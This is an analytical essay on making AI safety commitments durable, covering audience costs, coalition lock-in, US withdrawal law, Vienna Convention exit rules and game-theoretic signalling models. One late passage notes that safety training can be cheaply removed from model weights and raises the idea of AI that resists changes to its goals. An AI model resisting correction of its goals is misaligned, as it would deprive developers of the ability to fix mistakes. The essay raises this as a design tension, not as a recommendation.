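# Can international AI safety commitments be made costly to abandon? Audience costs and coalition lock-in

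## Why AI safety promises are easy to drop

An AI safety commitment is a public promise to limit how one develops or uses AI. Governments make these promises in joint statements and agreements, and labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) publish them as company policy. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The broad idea outlasted Biden's presidency. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By contrast, in February 2026 Anthropic, the lab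 behind the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' abilities far outran safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

### The commitment problem

A government that benefits from making a promise may later benefit from breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it does harm before anyone breaks a promise. Suppose two governments would both prefer a joint cap on the size of AI training runs to an unrestrained race. Each can see that in two years the other might be able to pull far ahead by ignoring the cap, and that no court could stop it. So each has reason to doubt the other's word from the start, and perhaps to refuse to sign, or to sign and quietly prepare to race.

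A little notation helps. Let $V$ be what a party expects to get from keeping the arrangement going, $P$ the penalty it would pay for breaking its promise, and $G$ what it would gain by breaking it. The party keeps the promise as long as

$$V + P \ge G.$$

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a government values the training cap at 10 and would lose trust worth 4 by breaching it. It keeps the cap as long as it would gain less than 14 from a breach. If an advance in AI raises that gain to 20, the government breaks the cap, though it may have been sincere when it signed and may think AI just as dangerous as before.

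The inequality above assumes a single actor, but in practice a state or a company makes the promise, and its leaders change. An inherited commitment is a promise made by a leader's predecessor. The new leader faces the same inequality, but $V$ may be low because the leader's supporters dislike the agreement, and $P$ may be low because it is hard to accuse people of breaking a promise they never made.

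AI makes all three quantities unusually unstable. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on training compute signed by the NATO countries and China, assuming they have no technical means of halting each other's AI development. Few material factors would then bind the great powers, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI still have something to gain from trading with states that lack it, which is uncertain. The reputational penalty for abandoning the agreement could therefore shrink just as the benefit of abandoning it grows. Finke also expects governments to revise their view of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other policy areas.

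### Raising the price of a breach

One remedy is to increase $P$ by promising in public. An audience cost is the political or reputational penalty that a leader, state or lab suffers for breaking a public commitment, beyond any penalty for the act itself. Voters who are frightened of dangerous models may punish a government for allowing one even if it promised nothing, so only the extra punishment for breaking a promise counts as an audience cost. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists such public pledges among its "costly signals", which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. It calls this method "tying hands", and its examples include votes in international bodies and public commitments to test AI models.

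Coalition lock-in works mostly through $V$. It is the durability a commitment gains when domestic groups or partner states benefit from it, or have invested in it, and resist ending it. These groups might include auditors whose business is inspecting AI models, or labs that have already paid for compliance and do not want rivals to undercut them by avoiding it. If some of them belong to the leader's supporting coalition, the groups whose backing keeps a leader in office, ending the commitment hurts the leader politically at home. Because this resistance does not depend on anyone remembering who made the promise, lock-in should in theory pass to a successor more easily than an audience cost does, but that needs to be checked against evidence.

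Parties can also abandon a commitment in two ways. They can exit, which means leaving it openly, lawfully or not, or they can defect, which means breaking it while formally remaining a party. One country, the United States, has left the Paris Agreement on climate change, but Finke notes that only 57 of the agreement's 194 parties had filed their plans for cutting emissions by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. Deterring exit does not by itself prevent defection and may encourage it, because Finke judges that a signatory that feels too tightly bound becomes more likely to violate the agreement.

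### Who can end what

A promise's legal form partly determines how hard it is to drop. American law deserves the most attention because Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China in AI, and a limit on AI that Washington can leave at will is not worth much to anyone else.

The weakest form of commitment between states is the political declaration, a statement that its makers do not intend to be legally binding. A state can abandon one at any time without violating international law, according to *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2018) by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for the US Congress. A president who can make a declaration alone can also end it alone, and the only consequence is how other governments choose to respond. Declarations can be made quickly. Biden and Xi made theirs two months before Biden left office, and New Hampshire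 Public Radio (2024) reported that it was the first time China had made such a statement. Declarations can also help prepare for binding agreements (CRS, *International Agreements (Part I)*, 2023). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) observes that many AI initiatives so far rely on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles.

An executive agreement is binding under international law, but the president enters into it without the Senate's consent. If it rests only on the president's constitutional powers, a president can also end it alone. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, place the Paris Agreement in this class and describe how Barack Obama joined it, Trump withdrew, Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again. Congress has more control over agreements that rest on a statute,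 because it can write the terms of termination into the law. It can also force an exit, as it did in 1986 when it overrode President Reagan's veto and instructed the Secretary of State to end an air services agreement with South Africa. Lawyers disagree about whether a president can alone end an agreement that Congress approved after the signing.

The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. Joining requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but the Constitution has no provision for leaving, as law professor Jean Galbraith notes in Axios' *Trump's exit from UN climate groups ignites legal debate* (2026). Presidents have withdrawn on their own authority. Members of Congress sued when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan and when George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the courts dismissed both cases without deciding who holds the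 power to withdraw. Congress tried to impose a waiting period for leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over other members' territory. The Justice Department's lawyers replied that this interfered with the president's exclusive authority. In January 2026 Trump announced the country's withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved unanimously in 1992.

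Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argues that a president has no general power to withdraw from agreements unilaterally, and that exit should require the same degree of consent as entry. The courts have not adopted this "mirror image rule". Nevitt and Patel find the rule compelling but conclude that presidents can in practice leave and rejoin major agreements at will, so other countries cannot rely on American commitments that "may evaporate with each change of administration". In any case, treaties make up less than 7 percent of US international agreements since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service.

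A domestic statute is the only form of commitment that is as hard to undo as it was to make. Both houses of Congress must vote to repeal it, and the president must sign the repeal or Congress must override the veto. Statutes can also support international promises, since many treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* cites a Supreme Court ruling that Congress may amend or repeal such a law like any other. Some scholars who accept that a president can withdraw from a congressionally approved agreement without Congress still maintain that the implementing law stays in force until Congress acts. But a statute by itself is not a promise to a foreign government, and its durability at home may or may not reassure a rival state deciding whether to hold back its own AI programme.

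Company policy is the easiest kind of commitment to change. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which used to contain the pause pledge, as a "voluntary framework". The company can rewrite it without a legislature's vote or a partner's agreement, and its published version history lists four versions that took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. Such policies do sometimes become law, and a company's board cannot on its own drop what a legislature has copied into a statute. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the labs' frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

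### The default rules for leaving a treaty

In international law, the word "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states, including what Americans call executive agreements. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets the default rules. A state must perform its treaties in good faith (Article 26), cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27), and can withdraw only by a route that the treaty or the Convention provides (Article 42). A change of government is not one of those routes, so under international law a new president is still bound by the treaties a predecessor made.

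Under Article 54, a state can ordinarily leave a treaty either by following the treaty's own terms or, at any time, with the consent of all the parties. Most modern agreements have an exit clause, so in practice the negotiated terms usually determine how a state can leave.

Article 56 covers treaties that have no withdrawal clause. A state may not withdraw from one unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

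Article 62, on a "fundamental change of circumstances", is the one most likely to tempt a government that wants out of an AI agreement. Its conditions are narrow:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent;
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused, or use the article to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. Finke suggests that the most likely AI case would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Such a change might well meet the second and third conditions. The requirement that nobody foresaw the change looks much harder to meet, because anyone negotiating an AI agreement today expects fast progress and worries about outsiders catching up.

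### Four tests of durability

A commitment's legal form determines who may end it, but has much less bearing on whether they will want to. That depends more on whether $V + P \ge G$ still holds. The inequality can fail in four ways that matter for AI, and each gives a test.

- **Does the commitment survive a new leader?** In the pure case the supporting coalition stays the same and only the person changes, as when a board replaces a chief executive. What moves is mainly $P$, since the successor gave no promise.
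- **Does it survive a new supporting coalition?** Now the groups that valued the commitment may be out of power, and the groups in power may want it gone. American membership of the Paris Agreement has followed the party in the White House. An election that changes the governing party usually changes the leader and the coalition on the same day, which makes it hard to tell from such cases which of the two did the damage.
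- **Does it survive a partner's breach?** Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention*, a serious breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other side to suspend or end it. With more parties the rules are tighter, but any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of everyone in the treaty. A cap on AI development would probably fit that description, because one state's breach could leave all the others behind. So the law offers such an agreement little protection against unravelling after the first violation, and the protection would have to come from the other members' interest in carrying on.
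- **Does it survive a rise in the gain from breaking it?** A penalty large enough to deter a breach today may be too small once AI has raised $G$, which is the power shift problem. No change of leader is needed for this. Anthropic had the same chief executive when it made its pause pledge and when it dropped it, and part of the reasoning, as one executive put it in Semafor's account, was that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The US–Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons has probably not faced this test yet, since neither government has had an obvious advantage to gain by handing the launch decision to a machine.

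## The theory of audience costs, applied to promises of restraint

Political scientists developed the theory of audience costs to explain threats of war, so most of its formal results concern governments trying to prove that they will fight. An AI safety commitment is usually an assurance, a promise not to do something harmful, so only part of the theory applies to it.

### How a public threat becomes believable

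*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis between two states as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses what was in dispute and also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that conceding a piece of territory would cost a government 5 and fighting for it would cost 8. On the first day the audience cost is 1, so backing down costs 6 and the government prefers that to fighting. After two weeks of speeches and troop movements, the audience cost has reached 4. Backing down now costs 9, so the government prefers war. Its rival can work this out too, and so has a reason to concede if it wants to avoid a war.

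A government that would lose 20 by fighting and is only bluffing does better to back down early or never start escalating, because each day of escalation adds to what it will lose by backing down, which it will probably have to do. The governments still escalating late in a crisis are therefore mostly those that would fight, so the other side can treat continued escalation as evidence of willingness to fight.

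The side whose audience costs rise faster reaches the point of no return sooner. Fearon's main result is that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Once the crisis has begun, visible differences in military strength, or in how much each side cares about the prize, have no direct effect on which side backs down. Fearon expected democracies to have stronger audiences, and so to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states.

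Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, reduces the argument to five premises:

- backing down costs a leader something beyond the stakes;
- this cost rises as the crisis escalates;
- it can rise so far that war becomes preferable to conceding;
- the leader has no other means of coercing the opponent;
- the threat does not make it costlier for the opponent to concede.

The first three matter most, and Slantchev points out that Fearon's model assumes them without explaining them. Fearon appeals to domestic opponents who would deplore an "international loss of credibility, face, or honor", but that does not show why voters would gain by punishing a leader. Slantchev also reads the link to democracy as a working hypothesis that Fearon added to the model rather than derived from it.

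### Four kinds of costly signal

In a second paper, in 1997, Fearon distinguished tying hands from sinking costs. A leader who ties their hands is penalised only if they later back down. Sinking costs means spending money immediately that can't be recovered. Sunk costs don't change the later choice between fighting and conceding, so they can only work by revealing who was willing to spend the money. Few actions do only one of these. Mobilising troops costs money at once, but it also improves a state's chances in a war and embarrasses a leader who then sends the troops home.

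Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that two yes-or-no properties define Fearon's pair: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender's later actions. These properties give four combinations, but researchers had named only two. Quek called the others installment costs and reducible costs.

The sender incurs an installment cost later, whatever it does. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek estimates at about $260 million a year for a base in a NATO country. The sender incurs a reducible cost now and recovers it by following through. Quek's example is bomb shelters, which are an expense in peacetime but reduce a country's losses in a war, so a state that has built them can threaten war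 more believably. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the Guantanamo base, which would also have reduced American losses in a war.

Quek tested all four signals in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. Each participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text described one kind of signal and gave its cost as 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. These were the average ratings:

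| Signal | Sender pays | Cost depends on later conduct | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small payment improved credibility only when the sender could recover it by following through. For the other three types of signal, one that cost 2 was no more credible than one that cost 0. Even a signal with a high installment cost was not significantly more convincing than a free one.

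I would not rely heavily on this result as evidence that a modest deposit could back an AI agreement, though it is encouraging. The four zero-cost conditions describe almost the same situation, but their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone changed ratings by more than a point. Reducible costs showed the steepest rise partly because they started lowest, and at a cost of 10 they were level with tying hands. The participants were also members of the public judging a fictional threat, and officials judging a rival's promise of restraint might reason differently.

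CSET applied the same four categories to AI in 2023. Its examples of sunk costs include licensing requirements for algorithms and large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs include long-running verification of AI systems and tools that track chip use in data centres. Reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand.

That last example fits the definition only loosely. A lab that understands its models better benefits whether or not it keeps a safety promise, whereas a deposit is returned only if the promise is kept. CSET also warns that officials who lack the right technical context may misread signals, and that a company may weigh the costs differently from the government of the country where it is based.

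### What changes when the promise is an assurance

When a government backs down from a threat, everyone can see that the deadline has passed and it has not attacked. Breaking an assurance requires an action, which a government can often take secretly, for example by training an oversized model in a data centre that inspectors do not know about, and an audience cannot punish a breach it does not know about.

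Leaders who back down from a threat also give up a prize, but those who break an assurance usually gain one, which voters may be glad to share. A crisis may be over in weeks, while an assurance about AI has to last for years, probably without the public confrontation that raises audience costs in Fearon's model.

Because a breach may stay hidden, the penalty becomes a gamble. Let $d$ be the probability that others detect the breach and $A$ the audience cost if they do. The expected penalty, $d \times A$, takes the place of $P$ in the earlier inequality. If $G$ now means the gain from a breach after subtracting $V$, the value of keeping the arrangement going, a leader keeps the promise when

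$$d \times A > G.$$

Take an audience cost of 12 for the leader who made the promise, and suppose that the audience holds a successor responsible for only 30 percent of it:

| Leader | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Gain from breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 6 | 10 | Breaks the promise |
| Original | 0.9 | 10.8 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Successor | 0.9 | 3.24 | 10 | Breaks it |
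| Original | 0.9 | 10.8 | 50 | Breaks it |

With a gain of 10, the original leader keeps the promise only if the chance of detection is above 83 percent, so good inspections can make the difference. Inspections alone cannot make a successor keep the inherited promise, because a successor who was certain to be caught would still lose only 3.6. At a detection rate of 90 percent, the successor would keep it only if the audience imposed about 93 percent of the original audience cost, or if the penalty came from another source. Once the gain reaches 50, detection hardly matters, because even an original leader who was certain to be caught would lose only 12.

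The discount for successors has some basis in the theory. *Accountability of Politicians in International Crises and the Nature of Audience Cost* describes the standard version, in which leaders incur audience costs for backing down in crises they started themselves. A new leader who drops a predecessor's promise can even tell voters that doing so keeps a promise of their own.

### Punishing the leader and forgiving the country

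In *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, McGillivray and Smith (2000) supply the motive for punishment that Fearon's model lacks and reach a different conclusion about successors.

Their model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two countries. In their example, each country gets 3 points in a round when both cooperate and 2 when both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. In the usual solution, the grim trigger, a country that has been cheated never cooperates again. A country that cheats therefore gains one point in that round and loses one in every later round. The later losses deter cheating only if the country is patient enough, which here means that its discount factor $\delta$, the value today of one point in the next round, is at least 0.5.

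McGillivray and Smith aim the punishment at the leader. Partners refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated for as long as that leader stays in office, and start again with the successor. Voters in the cheating country can then keep their leader and get 2 a round, or pay a one-off cost $K$ to remove the leader and get 3 a round. They should remove the leader if

$$K \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

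which allows a cost of up to 1 when $\delta$ is 0.5 and up to 9 when it is 0.9.

This holds even if the voters liked the breach. Their best outcome may be to keep the 4 points and then dismiss the leader who won them. A leader who foresees this and wants to keep the job will not cheat. If holding office is worth 10 points a round, a discount factor of only 1/11 (about 0.09) is enough to deter cheating.

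That figure slightly overstates how well the mechanism works, because the voters' condition must also hold. At a discount factor of 1/11, voters would accept a loss of no more than a tenth of a point to remove a leader, and real elections and impeachments usually impose a larger loss. The problem mostly disappears when voters are more patient.

McGillivray and Smith's main illustration is Jordan. The Gulf states cut economic ties with it after King Hussein declined to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although it had changed few policies. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the model to agreements of varying depth and to partners who can misread each other's conduct. It finds that leaders who are easy to replace can commit to deeper and more reliable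 cooperation.

The mechanism has two demanding requirements. First, voters must know that the penalty will end when the leader goes. A Hoover Institution essay that draws on the same research argues that American threats lose force when foreign citizens do not know this. Second, both countries must be able to remove their leaders fairly easily. If either cannot, cooperation is no easier to sustain than under the ordinary grim trigger. This is a serious limitation for an agreement between the United States and China, because Chinese voters cannot vote Xi Jinping out.

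The model implies that inherited commitments are more durable than the 30 percent in the table suggests. A new leader starts with a clean record, but partners punish any leader who cheats, whoever signed the agreement. If partners treat the breach as the new leader's own act, the successor faces the full audience cost of 12 and, with detection at 0.9, keeps the promise.

Lawful exit complicates this because a new president who gives notice and leaves an agreement under its terms has not cheated in the ordinary sense. Partners would have to decide in advance whether to shun that president anyway. Term limits are another difficulty. Leaders in the model fear losing future years in office, but a president in a final term has none to lose and, under the model's assumptions, would cheat to gain the extra point. A party that hoped to win the next election might restrain such a president, but only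 if partners held the party responsible too. McGillivray and Smith leave open whether the responsible agent is a leader, a party or a whole bureaucracy.

AI adds a problem that the Jordanian case did not have. If a leader breaks a cap on training and the country ends up with a far more capable model, the next leader inherits that model. Partners could forgive the new leader and resume cooperation, but the country would still have the model it gained by breaking the cap. They might have to forgive the new leader only on the condition that the model is deleted or put under joint control.

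### A promise not to use overwhelming power

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider the hardest version of the AI case, in which the United States seems likely to develop AI that would give it a "decisive strategic advantage". This means it could get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. A rival that feared for its survival might attack first. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to use the advantage to destroy other countries' sovereignty, which they call "trampling". They doubt that such an advantage is technically certain, but fear of it could be enough to make a rival attack.

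They turn Fearon's setup round, so that a state tries to show restraint where Fearon's state tried to show that it would fight:

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It chooses a signal.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. A war costs each side 20, say.
3. If the rival holds back, the United States gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Trampling is worth 50 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and it costs the rival 100.

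(The three figures are invented; Patell and Guest use letters.) A public promise prevents both war and trampling if the penalty for breaking it is at least 50. The model has no term for detection, presumably because trampling a country could not go unnoticed. When the penalty is that large, both types of government make the promise and keep it, so the rival never learns which type it faces and does not need to. This differs from Fearon's crises, in which a costly signal separates sincere governments from bluffers.

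Sunk costs fail for a related reason. A restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 70, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to win 50 later. The aggressive government will therefore accept any cost that the restrained one will, and raising the cost deters the restrained government first. Installment costs have the same defect. This counts against treating licensing schemes and testing facilities as proof of good intentions in such a case. The verification systems on CSET's list could still help with ordinary agreements by raising $d$.

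Tying hands can work in principle, but only if the penalty is far larger than normal audience costs. Patell and Guest find the power shift problem especially severe here, because a dominant state might no longer need the cooperation that others could withhold. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. They still expect some penalty, because a country might rather prosper and be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they do not think it would be enough.

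They call their second difficulty the type shift problem. Standard signalling models assume that a government's intentions stay fixed, but officials change their minds and elections replace them. A rival might believe that the United States is restrained today but could become aggressive by the time it has its advantage. With the figures above, the rival attacks if it thinks the chance of such a change is above 20 percent, which is the cost of war divided by the cost of being trampled. A rival that expected a 5 percent chance of change each year would pass that threshold in the fifth year.

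The two problems are more closely linked than this calculation suggests. If the penalty is large enough to restrain an aggressive government, the United States will act the same way even if its government changes from restrained to aggressive. Changing intentions are dangerous when the penalty is too small, or when a new leader can escape it. A commitment meant to outlast the leader who made it therefore needs a penalty that would deter the most aggressive successor its partners consider plausible.

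### Deposits and technical limits

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals because the penalty is material. The United States could place money, assets or computing power in escrow with an independent third party, which would return them only if the promise held. The penalty would take effect even if nobody was angry. A successor who broke the promise would also forfeit the same deposit as the president who made it, so the 30 percent discount would disappear.

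The first obstacle is deciding when to return the deposit. If the United States gets it back on a fixed date, it can break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the owner can use without ever taking it back. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Another option is to hold the deposit until long after American AI passes some threshold, which would at least give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

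The size of the deposit is harder to settle. It would have to be worth more than 55 to outweigh a gain of 50 at a detection rate of 0.9. A sum that looks enormous now might look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. The deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as the prized historical artefacts that Patell and Guest mention. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take its deposit back by force. That would be harder if the custodian could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack, since the United States would have to strike the rival and the custodian at the same time.

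A related idea replaces the custodian with a mechanism that would automatically lock or destroy key American assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, when it detected a first strike. The detection would have to be reliable, because a false alarm could be disastrous and a rival might try to cause one. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept arrangements of this kind today, and they are not sure that it should.

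Technical limits instead remove the option to break the promise. Developers could try to build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, such as designing new weapons, or that refuse to use them even when the government asks. Military engineers could build "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to an attack. If a rival were sure that such limits worked, it could rely on the promise regardless of who governed the United States.

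A rival would find it hard to be sure that promised limits on AI systems were in place and would last. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo much of its safety training. The rival would have to inspect the systems it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking a large share of the computing power in the United States. Even a system that looked harmless could speed up research that led to new weapons, or help build a successor without the limits. Keeping the limits in every later generation would require AI that resists changes to its goals, but developers want to be able to change those goals in case they have made a mistake.

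Active shields would have to make up most of the arsenal and be hard to fool. An owner could fake an attack to unlock the weapons, and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep them locked. Narrower limits look more practical. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its location, which is easier than determining who started a war.

Patell and Guest also propose measures that need no new technology, including a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. A president who defied Congress would face a larger audience cost. Such a law would need careful drafting to cover AI-enabled strikes. A 2014 bill covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" that last more than a week, but an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours.

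### Why partial reassurance can be enough

Most of these difficulties depend on the rival being certain of the worst. Patell and Guest reply that a real government would be unsure whether AI could produce a decisive advantage, whether the United States was on course to get one, and whether it would then use that advantage against other countries. The rival would attack only if it judged the combined risk to be high enough, so a promise that falls well short of a guarantee can still prevent a war.

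Suppose the rival puts the first probability at 60 percent, the second at 70 percent given the first, and the third at 60 percent given both. The combined risk is about 25 percent, above the 20 percent at which it would attack. If public pledges, deposits and inspections together persuaded it to lower the third estimate to 45 percent, the risk would fall to about 19 percent and the rival would hold back. The reassurance might not have to last indefinitely, because the rival may expect to catch up.

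I find this reply persuasive while there is real uncertainty, but AI progress could end that uncertainty. If the rival became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States was about to have it, the United States would have to bring the third estimate below 20 percent just when it had the most to gain from breaking the promise.

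## The theory of coalition lock-in and exit rules

Coalition lock-in can come from groups at home or from partner states, and an agreement's exit rules affect how well either kind holds.

### How a promise acquires defenders

Suppose a government signs an agreement that requires labs to test their models before release and to admit outside auditors. Testing companies open to serve the labs, and a government agency hires inspectors. Exporters may gain access to markets that members close to outsiders. All these groups would lose something if the agreement ended.

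Labs may oppose the rules at first and defend them later. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a lab would have to spend 8 on testing facilities and 1 a year to run them, but would gain 2 a year because its rivals had to slow down too. Over five years it would gain 10 and pay 13, so it lobbies against the agreement. If the agreement passes anyway and the lab builds the facilities, it can't recover the 8 by ending the rules. Over the next five years, keeping the rules would bring it 10 and cost only 5, so it lobbies to keep them.

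The lab's support for the rules may not last. If a new technique would let the lab earn an extra 4 a year without the rules, the lab will want them removed, however much it has spent on complying. The power shift problem can therefore weaken lock-in as well as penalties.

An agreement's defenders also have to matter to whoever is in power. A few hundred auditors and inspectors can put little pressure on a president whose supporting coalition includes the labs and the chipmakers. An agreement is safer if its beneficiaries include groups that both main parties need. A government that expects to lose office could try to arrange this, for example by putting testing centres in places that vote for its opponents.

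Legislatures and courts add veto points, people or bodies that can block a change. In the United States, these veto points protect domestic rules better than they protect membership of an international agreement. Galbraith (2018) still saw a political barrier to leaving important agreements and noted that presidents had rarely tried to do so. Trump's decision to leave the UN climate convention suggests that the barrier is lower than it appeared in 2018.

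### Governments that bind their successors

Some governments try to limit their successors' choices. Most studies find that democracies keep their alliance commitments, even though their frequent changes of leader ought to make them unreliable allies. In *Democratic Reliability, Precommitment of Successor Governments, and the Choice of Alliance Commitment*, Mattes (2012) argues that this is because democratic governments can choose a type of alliance that leaves their successors less discretion. A defence pact commits future leaders to close military cooperation, whereas a consultation pact leaves them more discretion.

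Mattes expects a government to choose the defence pact when three conditions hold:

- its likely successors have different preferences about the alliance;
- it believes that it will soon lose power;
- the commitment does not cost it too much.

Data on alliances from 1945 to 2003 support this account, but only for what governments sign. A later government may still break or leave a pact designed to bind it.

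The government keenest to sign a binding AI agreement may be one that is about to lose an election to the agreement's opponents. The agreement would then face its hardest test almost immediately, when those opponents took office. The outgoing government may also run out of time to negotiate a treaty and get it through the Senate.

### Why one exit can end an agreement

Partner states can also lock each other in, because each gains from the others' restraint. Suppose ten countries have an agreement, and a country's weight is what its membership is worth to each of the others. Nine small members have a weight of 1 each, and one large member has a weight of 4. A small member loses 10 by complying, so it stays as long as the combined weight of the other members is at least 10.

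When everyone takes part, each small member gets 8 from the other small members and 4 from the large one, for a total of 12. If one small member leaves, the remaining small members get 11 each. If a second leaves, they get exactly 10 and still stay. If a third leaves, they get only 9, and everyone else leaves too. If the large member alone leaves, each small member gets only 8, which is less than it gives up by complying, so they all leave.

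Cutting the cost to 5 makes the group much more stable. The small members would then stay after the large one left, and three of them could also leave before the rest did.

| Cost of complying | Small exits the group survives while the large member stays | If the large member leaves first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | The group survives, and can lose 3 small members |
| 8 | 4 | The group survives, but one more exit ends it |
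| 10 | 2 | The group unravels |
| 12 | 0 | The group unravels |

If advances in AI raise the cost of restraint above 12, the agreement collapses even though no member has changed its leader or broken a rule.

The large member gets only 9 from the others, less than any small member gets, because it doesn't benefit from its own weight. The country whose exit would do the most harm therefore has the least to lose by leaving, unless complying is less of a burden for it or it receives something extra.

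Benefits reserved for members can help keep the small members in the coalition if the large member leaves. If members shared safety research that was worth 2 to each of them, the effect on the small members would be the same as cutting the cost from 10 to 8, which is just enough for them to stay. But the benefit has to continue after the large member leaves. If the large member is the United States and the benefit is access to American chips, the others may lose that access when the United States leaves, which is when they need it as a reason to stay.

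The example also assumes that a country loses the benefit of the others' restraint when it leaves, but often it would not. If nine countries refrain from building a dangerous model, the tenth is safer whether or not it has signed, and if it stays outside the agreement it can build one itself.

A minimum participation rule is one response to this free riding. Negotiators can specify that an agreement binds nobody until enough countries have joined, so that no country has to be bound first. They can also specify that it ends if membership falls too low. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* cites the 1952 Convention on the Political Rights of Women, which lapses if withdrawals leave fewer than six parties. Under the *Vienna Convention*, a treaty without such a clause can continue however few members remain.

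A rule that ends the agreement if membership falls below a minimum discourages free riding when membership is at that minimum, because a country that left would lose the benefit of everyone else's restraint. But one hostile new government could then end the agreement for all the others.

### Linking an agreement to trade

Another response is to penalize free riders through trade. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) studies agreements whose members supply a public good, such as a stable climate, and put tariffs on countries that do not. Cooperation on trade is easier to enforce than cooperation on a public good because trade takes place between pairs of countries, so if one country imposes a tariff, its partner can impose one back. A country that stops limiting its emissions harms everyone a little, and the others can't retaliate by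 raising their own emissions without also harming each other.

Their experiment had five players. Each could contribute to the public good, which gave every player 2 points, or keep 5 points. Keeping the points always earned a player 3 more than contributing, but each player got 10 if everyone contributed and only 5 if nobody did. Players also earned $b$ points from free trade with each partner, but none from a partner they were in a tariff war with.

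Linking the two issues can work only if free trade with everyone is worth more than free riding. With $N$ players, $\alpha$ for the points a player can keep and $\beta$ for what one contribution gives each player, the condition is

$$b(N-1) > \alpha - \beta.$$

If the condition fails, every player still does best by staying out, and linkage achieves nothing. If it holds, the result is a coordination game, in which each player does best by doing what enough of the others do. Everyone joining is stable, but so is nobody joining. A player gains by joining only if the number of others who have joined is above a tipping point:

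$$\hat{k} = \frac{N-1}{2} + \frac{\alpha - \beta}{2b}.$$

When $b$ is 3, the tipping point is 2.5, so a country does better by joining once three others have joined. When $b$ is 1, the tipping point rises to 3.5, and joining is better only if all four others join. The tipping point is always more than half the number of other countries, so a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will find it safer to stay out.

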